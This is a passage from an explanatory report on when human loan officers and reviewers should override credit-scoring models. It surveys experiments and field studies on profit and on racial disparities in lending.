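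Harding and Vasconcelos also conclude that a small number of managers account for many of the algorithm's errors. They found 14 managers out of 328 whose ratings were significantly harder to predict, with errors nearly three times the average. But at the 5% significance level they used, about 16 managers would stand out by chance, so these 14 may not be unusual.

The study measures only whether the algorithm agreed with the managers. It doesn't test whether either was right about the risk, partly because the data contain only 359 defaults.

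### Laboratory studies of advice on loans

Experiments can show whether people follow a model when it is right and resist it when it is wrong, because the researchers know the correct answers. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict loan defaults with the help of a risk model. The participants could not judge the model's accuracy or their own, and did not rely on the model more when it performed better.

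Knowing more about lending may help reviewers depart from a score when it is wrong. Murat Dikmen and Catherine Burns (2022) had non-experts invest in a simulated peer-to-peer loan market with an AI assistant. Participants who received background knowledge from lending experts relied less on the assistant when it was wrong, but their overall investment results were no better.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants used 11 facts to judge whether an applicant was creditworthy, saw an AI's advice and then decided again. Some could explore the reasons for the advice on a dashboard, and others could ask a chatbot. Both groups relied on the AI too much, and a chatbot that used a large language model made the problem worse. Good explanations can apparently make people feel they understand a recommendation without helping them spot a bad one. The participants had only the 11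 facts, though, so they had less reason to disagree with the AI than an officer with a full file.

Professionals can make the opposite mistake. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. The bankers chose between two loan applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier received money in a game and decided how much to pay back. Each banker's pay depended on how much a borrower they had chosen returned. The human resources staff made similar choices between job applicants.

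About two-thirds of the participants saw grades from an AI that predicted how each applicant would perform. Most would have earned more by always following the grades. But even when the two applicants' grades were far apart, participants chose the better applicant only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. They earned no more than participants without the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and said they rarely found out whether its advice had been right.

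These experiments can't predict how often a bank's officers will depart from a score. The online participants had little experience of lending, and the professionals compared pairs of applicants instead of deciding on one application at a time. An officer's incentives and access to documents probably affect that rate more than anything in a laboratory interface.

A field experiment with real loan evaluators comes closer to actual lending, and it supports judging overrides by their quality rather than their frequency. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) interviews the experiment's author, Tian Lu of Arizona State University. Some evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation and others could not. Evaluators who saw these factors did not disagree with the algorithm substantially more often, but their overrides were more selective and more effective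 because they could spot cases in which the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other.

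## Whether overrides improve lending decisions

An override is worth making if the lender does better than it would have by following the score. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same loan, so researchers either compare similar loans that people and software decided separately, or give some reviewers more freedom than others. Software usually makes better decisions than people who work without it. People who start from a model's recommendation sometimes improve on it. The gains are small on average, and they depend on what the reviewers know, how the lender pays them and what they see on their screens.

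### Software against people

The best comparison comes from one of the ten largest US car lenders, which in 2013 introduced software that could make lending decisions without a person. The lender randomly assigned each application to the software or to its underwriters. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) covers about 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships, which led to about 140,000 loans.

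The software's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the underwriters' loans, with a profit rate of 29.1% compared with 26.4%. The software charged an average of 0.44 percentage points more interest, yet its borrowers defaulted 6.8% less often, a difference of only 1.6 percentage points. These were risky loans, and more than a fifth defaulted in each group.

Part of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. Lenders bid against each other for a dealer's customers, and an underwriter can win more bids by charging less. The lender also required an exception and a higher interest rate when a loan to a high-risk borrower exceeded 125% of the car's value, so an underwriter who wanted a risky customer had a reason to keep the loan just under that limit.

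The loans that underwriters made just under the cutoff did go to riskier borrowers, at unusually low rates. Three years later, the software's loans in that range had a default rate 8 points lower than that of the underwriters' loans, and a profit advantage of 27.9%. The officers at the European bank, who re-entered customers' figures until the rating passed, had also clustered around a cutoff.

The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters' results got much worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the software's stayed fairly stable. In the 2021 figures, the software's advantage in profit rate was 1.9 points among the quarter of borrowers with the highest credit scores and 4.1 points among the quarter with the lowest.

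This result is uncomfortable for lenders that send difficult cases to people, but these underwriters had little to add. The lender buys loans from dealers, so an underwriter had probably never met the borrower. According to an appendix by Jansen and colleagues, the lender also gave underwriters simplified guidelines for weighing factors such as credit score and income. Someone who applies a simplified model to much the same data is unlikely to beat the full model.

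The profit figures are per loan, and a lender that charges more interest may win fewer bids, so the software's advantage in total profit could be smaller. Software can also lose its advantage when conditions change. In a paper on car lenders, Sarah Khoei found that after the Covid-19 pandemic began, loans approved by software got worse relative to loans approved by people. The likely reason is that the models had learned from earlier years. But Khoei's comparison wasn't a randomized trial, and the lenders may have sent different kinds of customers to their underwriters than to the software.

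### What officers miss and what they find out

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, looked more closely at why officers do worse, studying a large Chinese lender that randomly assigned small businesses to its officers. The officers saw each borrower's personal details and accounts, could phone for more information, and mainly decided how much to lend.

Liu trained a machine-learning model on some of the loans to predict repayment. Using the model's predictions for the remaining loans, Liu calculated that reallocating larger loans to the borrowers most likely to repay would have raised profit by at least 38%. This figure is an estimate, since nobody received the reallocated loans.

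Liu then fitted a separate model to each officer's decisions to see which facts the officer had used. The repayment model relied on 147 variables, but each officer's decisions reflected only 25 to 56 of them. Officers also tended to weigh each fact separately and add up the results. A simple sum of this kind explained 83% to 92% of the variation in their decisions, but only 66% of the variation in the repayment model's predictions, because in that model the importance of one fact could depend on others.

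The officers also overreacted to striking bad news. Large negative figures appeared in the accounts of 28.1% of the borrowers who defaulted, but also of 15.8% of those who didn't. Officers gave borrowers with such figures smaller loans than the risk justified.

The officers had information that the model lacked. Liu treated the part of each decision that the recorded data couldn't explain as a measure of soft information, and it strongly predicted repayment, which random whims would not have done. Officers also gathered more soft information when something in the accounts stood out. A later version of *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* calls such facts "red flags" that show officers where to ask questions. For example, when a shop's cash flow falls suddenly, it makes more sense to phone the owner than to cut the loan automatically.

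Liu also combined the two by retraining the model on loans made by the officers who were best at collecting soft information, so that it gave more weight to recorded facts that tend to go with good soft information. On past loans, this version did better than either the officers or the original model.

An older study was more favourable to officers. Wang, in *Why hire loan officers*, used data from 2010 to 2013 on about 32,000 borrowers of a Chinese lender that made unsecured cash loans to households and small businesses. Wang compared the officers with a policy based only on hard information, which included more than 700 facts about each borrower. In the version that the World Economic Forum (2014) republished, Wang concluded that the officers were valuable despite their biases.

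The two studies differed in their lenders, models and methods, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Neither tested what happens when officers see a model's recommendation and can change it.

### A slider for suppliers

Suppliers that let customers pay after delivery are lending them money, an arrangement called trade credit. Many suppliers have thousands of customers and can't study them all, so some buy scores from Credit2B, a US company that pools suppliers' records of who pays on time. Its model scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit limit.

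*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with Credit2B that gave some suppliers more freedom to depart from the model's recommended limit. Starting on 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers saw a slider on the website that started at the recommended limit, with a note telling them to move it if they had private information about the customer. The other suppliers saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew about the experiment, which covered close to 500,000 customers.

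Once the slider was available, the gap between recommended and actual credit grew 18% more among suppliers that had it than among those that didn't. Suppliers with the slider moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall, typically balancing a few large increases with smaller cuts. They did better than the other suppliers, judged by customers' later payments and credit scores.

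The reduction in risk came entirely from customers that were private firms with no published accounts and no social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms with social media accounts. Costello and colleagues infer that the model already captured, from public sources, much of what a supplier would know about those firms.

The slider made credit risk worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for, but those customers also placed more orders, which may have justified the risk. Suppose a supplier sells goods for 100 that cost it 70. If the customer has a 20% chance of not paying, the expected profit is 0.8 × 100 − 70 = 10. The supplier breaks even at a 30% chance of non-payment, far above the 16.7% in the earlier bank example, so an override that would be a mistake for a bank can make money for a supplier. The credit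 model predicted only late payment, not future sales.

The trial has several limits. Suppliers without the slider could still depart from the recommendation within their employers' rules, so the trial compares more freedom with less. It covered only three months after the launch, which is too short to see most long-run losses. Later credit scores are an imperfect measure of success because Credit2B's model produces them. A supplier who raised a customer's limit shortly before the score rose had predicted the model's output, which isn't quite the same as avoiding a default. The paper discloses that Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

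### What officers added at a Chinese lender

The Chinese lender that brought back its loan officers in 2023 provides more detailed evidence. For each application, its model recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who interviews the applicant and makes the final decision. Chen and colleagues started with the 28,198 loans that officers approved in 2024 and excluded those that customers were still repaying or that had missing data, which left 18,490 loans by 24 officers.

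They measured the officer's contribution to each loan as

(actual profit − estimated profit on the model's terms) ÷ amount borrowed.

In a worked example by Chen and colleagues, the model recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The customer borrowed 100,000 yuan, and the lender made 5,933. Chen and colleagues assume that the customer would have borrowed half as much with half the limit. On 50,000 yuan at 15.8%, the lender would have made 3,491. By this estimate, the officer's override made the lender an extra 2,442 yuan, or 2.4% of the amount borrowed.

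The officers' decisions produced an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, 1,044 yuan (8.6%) more than the estimated 12,109 on the model's terms. But as a share of the amount borrowed, the average contribution was only 0.2%, and the officers lowered the profit on about 43% of the loans. Their contributions ranged from a loss of 23.6% to a gain of 11.4%, even after Chen and colleagues trimmed the most extreme cases.

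Most of the gain came from lending more. The difference between the officer's amount and the model's explained far more of the variation in contributions than the interest rate or the term did. Loans that the model would have refused had contributions 1.75 points higher than other loans. This advantage vanished once Chen and colleagues accounted for the amount, rate and term, so overturning a refusal added no value beyond the terms the officer chose.

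Chen and colleagues then looked for conditions that made an officer's contribution larger or smaller. The table gives each condition's effect in yuan per 100 yuan borrowed. Figures in italics are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

| Condition | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.37 | *+0.26* | +0.48 |
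| Comment discussed the firm's prospects | 14% | +0.22 | *+0.02* | +0.47 |
| Comment mentioned family support | 13% | +0.46 | *+0.20* | +0.79 |
| Comment explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | *+0.15* |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | *−0.31* |
| Front-line staff worked in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | *−0.20* |
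| Officer was behind on approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower had loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents already in the model | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approval came in the busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 | *0.00* | −0.60 |
| Approval came near a public holiday | 5% | −0.39 | *−0.22* | −0.85 |

The first five rows cover soft information, which officers learned from interviews and acquaintances. Officers had to write down their reasons, and Chen and colleagues sorted these comments by topic with the help of a language model they had trained on 2,000 hand-sorted examples. One officer noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Comments about family support were associated with an extra 460 yuan of profit per 100,000 borrowed.

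**Hometown ties and supervision.** When a loan officer shared a home province with the borrower, it cost about 1,000 yuan per 100,000 lent. Chen and colleagues take this loss as a sign of favouritism, because local knowledge should have helped. The lender expects officers to visit the front-line staff who prepare applications, to make sure they don't misrepresent customers. Officers probably visit remote provinces less often, and they contributed less on loans from there.

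The lender displays officers' progress toward their targets live on a large screen in a meeting room to create peer pressure. Chen and colleagues counted an officer as behind if they had approved fewer loans so far that day than was typical by that time in the previous week. Officers were behind on 41% of the loans, and on those they contributed about 700 yuan less per 100,000. A hometown tie had a larger effect, but the target probably cost the lender more in total because it affected eight times as many loans.

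Officers approved the most loans between 10 and 11 in the morning and between 4 and 5 in the afternoon, and contributed slightly less at those times and around public holidays. The lender assigned applications randomly to officers but not to hours of the day, so the late-afternoon results may reflect different files rather than fatigue.

The evidence for algorithm aversion is weaker. Chen and colleagues reason that a model is especially good at complicated cases, such as a borrower who already owes money to other lenders, so officers who trusted it would be careful about changing its terms in those cases. Officers lost the most value there, but they may have trusted the model and misjudged a hard case. Officers who asked for documents the model had already processed may also have distrusted it, or may only have thought something in the file looked wrong. When Chen and colleagues analysed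 all the conditions together, the effect of these requests was no longer clear.

The twelve conditions, the month, the industry and the officer's identity together explain only about 3% of the variation in officers' contributions, so a manager who knew them all would still have little idea whether an officer's changes to a file would help or hurt.

### The pay change of July 2024

Before 1 July 2024, the lender paid its officers a salary and a bonus with no explicit reward for loan quality. From that date, it gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and to the default rate on loans the officer had approved in the previous 12 months.

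As the last two columns of the table show, notes about family support and business prospects became much more informative, and the losses from hometown ties and remote areas shrank until they were no longer distinguishable from zero. An officer who is accountable for a default has a reason to ask whether the daughters would really pay, and to be less generous to a borrower from the same hometown.

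Other losses grew after July. Officers who were behind on approvals lost more than before, perhaps because they now had to worry about quality while catching up. Officers also lost more on borrowers with loans elsewhere, and during the busiest hours, which had previously made no difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the model once their pay depended more on the results, and that the extra care tired them.

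The comparison has no control group, so other changes could explain part of the result. At about the same time, the lender separated the department that judges loans from the one that finds customers. By the autumn the officers also had several more months of experience with the model. The data include fewer loans from the second half of the year, and those that customers repaid quickly enough to be included may not be typical.

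### The objection to the profit estimate

In slides discussing the paper by Chen and colleagues, Miao Liu, who conducted the earlier study of Chinese officers, argues that the paper's main outcome is constructed. The lender never used the model's terms on these loans, so every figure for what the model would have earned depends on assumptions. Liu is most troubled by the assumption that a borrower would have been as likely to default on the model's terms as on the actual terms.

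Suppose the model recommends a limit of 100,000 yuan, but an officer approves 300,000. The borrower spends it all and defaults, although they could have repaid 100,000. This is the most damaging kind of override, but the calculation understates the harm because it assumes the borrower would have defaulted on the smaller loan too. That assumption also implies that the model's recommended terms contain no information about default, which is odd for a model built to assess risk.

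Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 15,513 loans that never fell ten or more days behind, and most of the results held. But the repeated analysis leaves out the loans that Liu is worried about.

The assumption about how much customers would borrow matters just as much. In the worked example, the customer borrowed 100,000 yuan, which was within the model's limit. If they had borrowed the same amount on the model's terms, the lender would have earned about 6,980 yuan at the higher interest rate, and the officer's contribution would be about −1.0% instead of +2.4%.

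Chen and colleagues consider this alternative unrealistic, because borrowing rises almost one for one with the limit. That pattern could also arise because officers give higher limits to customers who say they need more. When Chen and colleagues tried the alternative anyway, the losses from hometown ties, remote areas and falling behind on approvals remained clear, but three of the five measures of soft information no longer had a clear effect. The study is therefore stronger evidence that officers can do harm than that they add value.

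Liu also objects that the data contain only approved loans, since Chinese privacy law stops the lender from keeping records of refused applicants. An officer who wants to approve someone has a reason to look for supportive relatives and record them, but if unsupportive relatives lead to a refusal, the lender keeps no record of them. This would make soft information look more valuable than it is. The lender says officers rarely refuse an applicant whom the model would approve. Liu suggests reporting the exact share, and would worry little if it were under 5% but considerably more at 20% or 30%.

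The lender's debt collection methods also limit how far the result applies elsewhere. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company may phone a late payer's relatives and business contacts, visit in person and then sue. It almost always recovers at least the sum it lent. Approving a doubtful borrower therefore costs it much less than it would cost a lender that loses 6,000 on a default. The profit figures also leave out the harm this pressure does to the borrower's family.

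### Microloan evaluators and the model's reasons

Two field experiments on very small loans tested how the information on the screen affects reviewers. In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. Some evaluators saw limited information about the applicant and others saw much more, and some in each group also saw the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of the people or the algorithm alone, though the size of the improvement varied across the four arrangements.

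The algorithm was already very accurate, and Tian Lu told ASU News that the improvement came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected a specific error. Wrongful refusals fell without a significant rise in approvals of people who went on to default. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often. The more an evaluator's way of judging applicants differed from the algorithm's, the more they disagreed with it, but that difference alone did not improve decisions.

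Simple arithmetic shows why too much disagreement does harm. Suppose a model recommends refusing 1,000 applicants and is mostly right. Approving 900 of them would lose the lender an average of 900 each, and approving the other 100 would earn an average of 600 each. A reviewer can make money from this group only if

share of wrong refusals overturned ÷ share of right refusals overturned > (900 × 900) ÷ (100 × 600) = 13.5.

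In the earlier seeded test, Reviewer C overrode 80% of the wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones, a ratio of 8. Although C is a good judge, here C would earn 48,000 on the wrongly refused applicants and lose 81,000 on the correctly refused ones.

Close to the cutoff, the model is wrong more often and its mistakes cost less to reverse. If 400 of the 1,000 applicants would earn the lender an average of 300 each and the other 600 would lose it 400 each, the ratio only has to exceed 2, and C would make 72,000. The same reviewer should therefore leave most clear refusals alone and concentrate on the borderline ones.

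As described earlier, evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons were better at choosing when to override it because they could spot contradictions. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusing a shopkeeper a loan mainly because of unstable income, while listing regular monthly deposits as a point in the shopkeeper's favour. An evaluator can spot this contradiction without knowing how the model works, but only if the reasons are shown.

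Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a two-stage experiment at a large Asian microloan company that varied how much information evaluators had and whether they saw explanations of the machine's decision. Evaluators who had both a large amount of information and the explanations significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine's decisions, but those who had only one of the two did not improve on the machine.

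Lu and Zhang think the combination of an explanation and a fuller file made evaluators reconsider the case. The explanation drew attention to a feature of the applicant, and the fuller file let the evaluator connect it with something they had overlooked, which sometimes exposed a mistake by the machine. Evaluators can't check the explanation without the fuller file, and they may not know where to look in the file without the explanation.

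Showing more of the model's output can also make its mistakes harder to spot. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a pilot study on peer-to-peer loans. Participants followed correct recommendations more often than incorrect ones, even with no explanation. They tended to be worse at telling the two apart when they also saw the outcome the AI predicted, although this didn't necessarily make their final decisions worse. A predicted outcome mostly repeats the recommendation in another form, which makes the advice more vivid but gives the reviewer nothing to test.

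### Verification at LendingClub

*Second Opinions* (2026), by Henry Woo, Kyoungwon Kim and Dean Ryu, uses data from 2007 to 2020 from the US lending platform LendingClub. The platform picks some borrowers at random for verification by a human reviewer, even when their applications don't need it. Woo and co-authors compared verified and unverified borrowers whose recorded credit profiles were identical. Verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates, and the reviewers' changes helped to predict who would default.

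A higher rate can itself cause defaults by raising payments. Woo and co-authors used a disruption to LendingClub's funding in 2016 to separate this effect from the reviewers' judgement. They concluded that the reviewers had mainly identified borrowers who were riskier than the software had estimated. Since the software had the same recorded information, the reviewers must have interpreted it differently.

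Some of the increase may have been caution. Woo and co-authors describe a reviewer for whom one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the right interest rate for a borrower is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 14%, and that charging a point too little is three times as bad for the reviewer as charging a point too much, perhaps because managers notice defaults but not lost customers. The best estimate is 12%, but even with no further information about the borrower, the reviewer does best to charge 13%, which has a three in four chance of being high enough.

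The study therefore shows that reviewers knew something useful about risk, but not that they set the right prices. Its result also depends on the matching. LendingClub verifies some borrowers for a reason, and if that reason is missing from the data, the reviewers would look more perceptive than they were. Whichever explanation is correct, two people with the same credit profile could, strangely, pay different rates because a random draw sent one of them to a human reviewer.

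### Why the results differ

Reviewers did best when they could learn something the model didn't include. The suppliers dealt regularly with their customers, and the Chinese officers had half an hour with each applicant, while the car underwriters had only a file and a set of guidelines. This suggests that lenders could choose applicants for the referral band partly by how much an officer might learn about them, instead of by score alone, as is usual. For example, two applicants may both score 590, one with a twenty-year credit history and the other with a two-year history. An officer who can phone them will probably learn more from the applicant with the shorter history. If the officer can't contact either applicant, the car-loan results suggest leaving both decisions to the software.

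The advantage also shrinks as models take in more data, as it did for the private firms with social media accounts. The Chinese lender's model draws on more than 20,000 variables, but it takes a loan officer to ask a borrower's daughters whether they would help.

The profit estimates leave out the cost of these conversations. An average gain of 1,044 yuan per loan has to cover at least half an hour of an officer's time, plus the time spent on applicants who were refused. At that gain, the average officer's 792 loans a year would bring in about 830,000 yuan, which would probably cover a salary. If Liu is right that the estimate is too generous, the interviews might not be worth their cost.

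The direction of reviewers' errors depended mostly on their incentives. Car-loan underwriters who wanted to win bids charged too little, officers who were behind on approvals lent on poor terms, and LendingClub's reviewers may have charged extra to be safe. Changing the pay at the Chinese lender corrected some of these errors and made others worse.

Some remedies don't involve pay. The lender already assigns applications at random, so it could, at almost no cost, avoid sending them to officers from the borrower's home province. It could also take down the approvals screen.

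The display matters because it determines what a reviewer has to do to disagree. Credit2B started its slider at the model's figure and asked reviewers for private information as the reason to move it. The Chinese lender requires officers to write down their reasons, and comments that explained a specific problem, such as a lawsuit about to end, were among the more reliable signs of a good decision. A lender could go further and ask the officer to name the fact the model lacked before the system accepts an override.

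## Whether overrides treat applicants equally

An override can make money for the lender and still be unfair. Suppose two applicants both score 560, below the earlier example's cutoff of 571 for automatic refusal, and both were recently unemployed for a few months. The officer phones one of them, hears a good explanation and approves the loan, but refuses the other without calling. If officers make that call more often for white applicants than for Black applicants, the lender is discriminating, even though it scored everyone the same way.

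Under US law, overriding scores differently because of applicants' race, sex or another protected characteristic is disparate treatment. This applies whether the officer dislikes a group or assumes, without checking, that its members are riskier. A scorecard used without overrides can still have a disparate impact if its neutral rules harm one group more than others.

Officers can also treat applicants unequally before there is a score to override. An applicant who earns 1,900 a month and pays 760 towards debts has a debt-to-income ratio of 40%. If the officer asks about other income and learns of a second job paying 400, the ratio falls to 33% and the score may rise above the cutoff. An applicant with the same finances whom the officer doesn't ask keeps the lower score. The lender's records would show no override for either applicant.

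### The examiner's test

A fair-lending examiner compares override rates between groups of applicants with similar scores. The table is an invented example of low-side overrides at a bank whose software refuses everyone who scores below 571.

| Score | White applicants | Approved by override | Black applicants | Approved by override | Black approvals at the white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 551–570 | 400 | 40 (10%) | 200 | 12 (6%) | 20 |
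| 531–550 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 200 | 6 (3%) | 10 |
| 511–530 | 100 | 2 (2%) | 300 | 3 (1%) | 6 |
| Total | 700 | 52 (7.4%) | 700 | 21 (3.0%) | 36 |

White applicants got overrides more than twice as often as Black applicants (7.4% against 3.0%). These totals exaggerate the difference in treatment, because more of the Black applicants had scores far below the cutoff, where officers rarely approve anyone. If officers had approved Black applicants at the white rate in each score band, 36 would have got loans instead of 21. About half of the gap therefore remains among applicants with similar scores. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in 20.

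The examiner then reads the files, looking for refused Black applicants who were at least as strong as white applicants whom officers approved. Suppose 30 of the 52 white applicants got overrides because they had large deposits at the bank. If Black applicants with similar deposits also got overrides, officers applied the policy evenly, and the remaining question is whether the policy itself is fair. If those Black applicants were refused, the bank has a disparate treatment problem.

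The test also has to cover high-side overrides, and many more applicants usually score above the cutoff than below it. It can't detect unequal help with applications, because that help has already changed the scores.

### Mortgage software against the lender's decision

The closest large-scale equivalent of the examiner's test is a study of US mortgage applications. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used confidential government data on nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders had run all of them through the automated underwriting systems of the government-backed mortgage agencies Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration. These systems can't use race, ethnicity or neighbourhood, and lenders don't have to follow their recommendations.

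Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The software alone would have refused 14% and 5%, so most of the gap existed before any underwriter made a decision. The average credit score was 685 for Black applicants and 726 for white applicants.

Bhutta and colleagues then compared applicants with the same recommendation, and later those who also had similar credit scores, debts, down payments, incomes and lenders. The table shows the difference from white applicants' refusal rate in percentage points.

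| Comparison | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Same software recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Also similar on the other recorded factors | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Similar applicants the software recommended | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Similar applicants it did not recommend | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The last two rows show that lenders were more likely to make high-side overrides against minority applicants and less likely to make low-side overrides in their favour. The gap is wider among applicants the software rejected, but the software recommended far more people than it rejected. Applied to the 676,000 Black applicants in the data, the gaps amount to roughly 10,000 extra refusals of people the software had recommended and 3,000 of people it hadn't. An examiner who checked only low-side overrides would miss most of these extra refusals.

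The remaining gap of 2 points is much smaller than the 8 points that Alicia Munnell and co-authors found for Black and Hispanic applicants in Boston in the early 1990s, but it isn't trivial when lenders refuse only 8% of white applicants. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) studied nearly all US mortgage applications. They also found that the gaps shrank once they accounted for creditworthiness, but they considered the remaining gaps economically meaningful.

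Bhutta and colleagues argue that even the 2 points overstate disparate treatment. Many lenders set stricter standards than the software does, for example on savings, which the data don't record. If Black applicants have less in savings on average, a lender that applies the same savings rule to everyone will refuse more of them, which will look like bias in the data. The software's recommendations support this explanation, because the software isn't given applicants' race. It was 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than white applicants who looked the same in the data, so it must have been using information that the data leave out. There was almost no such difference for Hispanic and Asian applicants.

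Comparisons across lenders support the same conclusion. Among the 100 largest lenders, the gap for Black applicants was 0.7 points at the most lenient third and 3.8 points at the strictest third. Strictness here means how readily a lender refuses white applicants with a given profile. Stricter lenders' loans also performed better, which suggests that their extra rules measured real risk. The gap was also larger at online lenders that automate more of the process. If underwriters' prejudice caused the gap, one would expect it to be smaller there.

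Unequal help could also produce part of this pattern. A strict lender probably asks for more documents, so applicants who get little help will be refused there more often than at a lenient lender. Lenders attributed many of the extra refusals to information they couldn't verify or to incomplete applications. In a survey of people who got a mortgage, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have to redo paperwork because of processing delays. The average for all borrowers was 21%.

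### What happens at the end of the month

In US mortgage lending, an underwriter decides whether to approve the loan. The loan officer is closer to a salesperson, who takes the application and helps the customer get it through. Frame, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Minority Representation at Mortgage Lenders*, found that minorities are significantly underrepresented among loan officers and that minority borrowers are less likely to complete an application. According to Bhutta and colleagues, the same research found that minority borrowers complete more applications when they deal with a minority officer.

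A salesperson's help becomes more valuable as a deadline approaches. *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes* (Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu, 2026) studies mortgages from 2018 to 2022. Applications arrive steadily through the month, but lenders make about half of their loans in the last week. Salespeople earn commission on volume and often have to meet monthly minimums. One sample contract requires three loans or $600,000 a month.

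In the first week of the month, Black applicants' approval rate was 2.4 percentage points lower than that of white applicants with similar finances and the same software recommendation. By the last week, the gap was about zero. Giacoletti and colleagues calculate that a 2.4-point difference is about the same as the effect of 25 extra points on a FICO score.

The gap narrowed more, by 3 to 3.3 points, when the salesperson had ranked in the bottom half of the lender's salespeople the month before. It also narrowed more at lenders where poor performers tend to lose their jobs. This compares the same person's better and worse months, so it doesn't depend on weaker salespeople having different customers. In older data, loans made to Black borrowers in the last week also performed relatively better, so salespeople weren't meeting their targets by pushing through bad loans.

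Borrowers have their own reason to close late in the month, because doing so reduces the interest they pay in advance. But Black applicants didn't respond to this saving more than others. Giacoletti and colleagues estimate that borrowers' preferences explain less than half of the narrowing, and probably about a quarter.

Another weakness is that the data give the date each loan closed, not the date the lender approved it. Suppose a lender approves 20 Black applicants and refuses five every week, an approval rate of 80%. If paperwork problems push five closings from the first week of the month to the last, the measured rate becomes 75% in the first week and 83% in the last, although the lender's decisions haven't changed. Black borrowers do report more delays, so delays may explain some of the narrowing. Giacoletti and colleagues' tests of borrowers' finances don't rule this out, because the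 lender may be the source of the delays.

An earlier version of the study, *Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination*, attributed at least half of the observed approval gap to salespeople's subjective judgement. The 2026 version replaces it and claims more cautiously that calendar deadlines narrow the gap. If extra effort at the end of the month closes part of the gap, savings or other risks missing from the data can't explain that part, since a salesperson's effort doesn't change an applicant's savings. The problem would be that applicants who needed more help got it only when salespeople were under pressure to make a sale.

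### Automated processing and Black-owned firms

In any study of ordinary loans, the lender may have known something about risk that the researcher didn't. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by studying the Paycheck Protection Program, which the US government set up in 2020 to support small businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders made the loans, but the government guaranteed them in full and fixed the amount at 2.5 times a firm's monthly payroll. Lenders therefore had no reason to care about default, and mostly had to decide whose application to process first.

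Howell and colleagues predicted the race of the owners of 4.2 million borrowing firms from their names and locations, which a bank employee would typically also see. Fintech lenders, which had automated the most, made 26.5% of their loans to Black-owned firms, compared with 6.2% at the four largest banks and 3.3% at small banks.

Different kinds of lender attract different customers, so these shares don't prove that automation mattered. Two other comparisons are more convincing. Some smaller banks handed application processing to a software company partway through the programme. The share of their loans going to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%, relative to similar banks that didn't automate. Adjusting for loan size, location and other characteristics of the firms reduced the rise to 4.3 points.

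Howell and colleagues also studied about 280,000 applications from Lendio, an online marketplace that sent each one to a lender more or less at random. Black-owned firms sent to fintech lenders were as likely as other firms to get a loan. Those sent to conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely than other firms to get a loan from that lender, and 5.8 points more likely to get no loan from the programme at all, so other lenders did not make up the gap.

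Automation helped partly by making small loans worthwhile for lenders. They earned a 5% fee on loans up to $350,000, or about $770 on the median fintech loan of roughly $15,000, and Black-owned firms tended to need smaller loans. But this doesn't explain the whole effect, which was stronger in places with more racial animus, as measured by racist internet searches, bias tests and housing segregation. Howell and colleagues conclude that automation also reduced discrimination by employees. One co-author works for Ocrolus, which digitises financial documents and supplied some of the data, though the Lendio and bank comparisons don't rely on that data.

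The banks automated the checking of payroll and paperwork but did not compute credit scores. The study therefore supports removing discretion from the queue, but it can't show what happens when software also decides who is too risky.

### When the recommendation itself is biased

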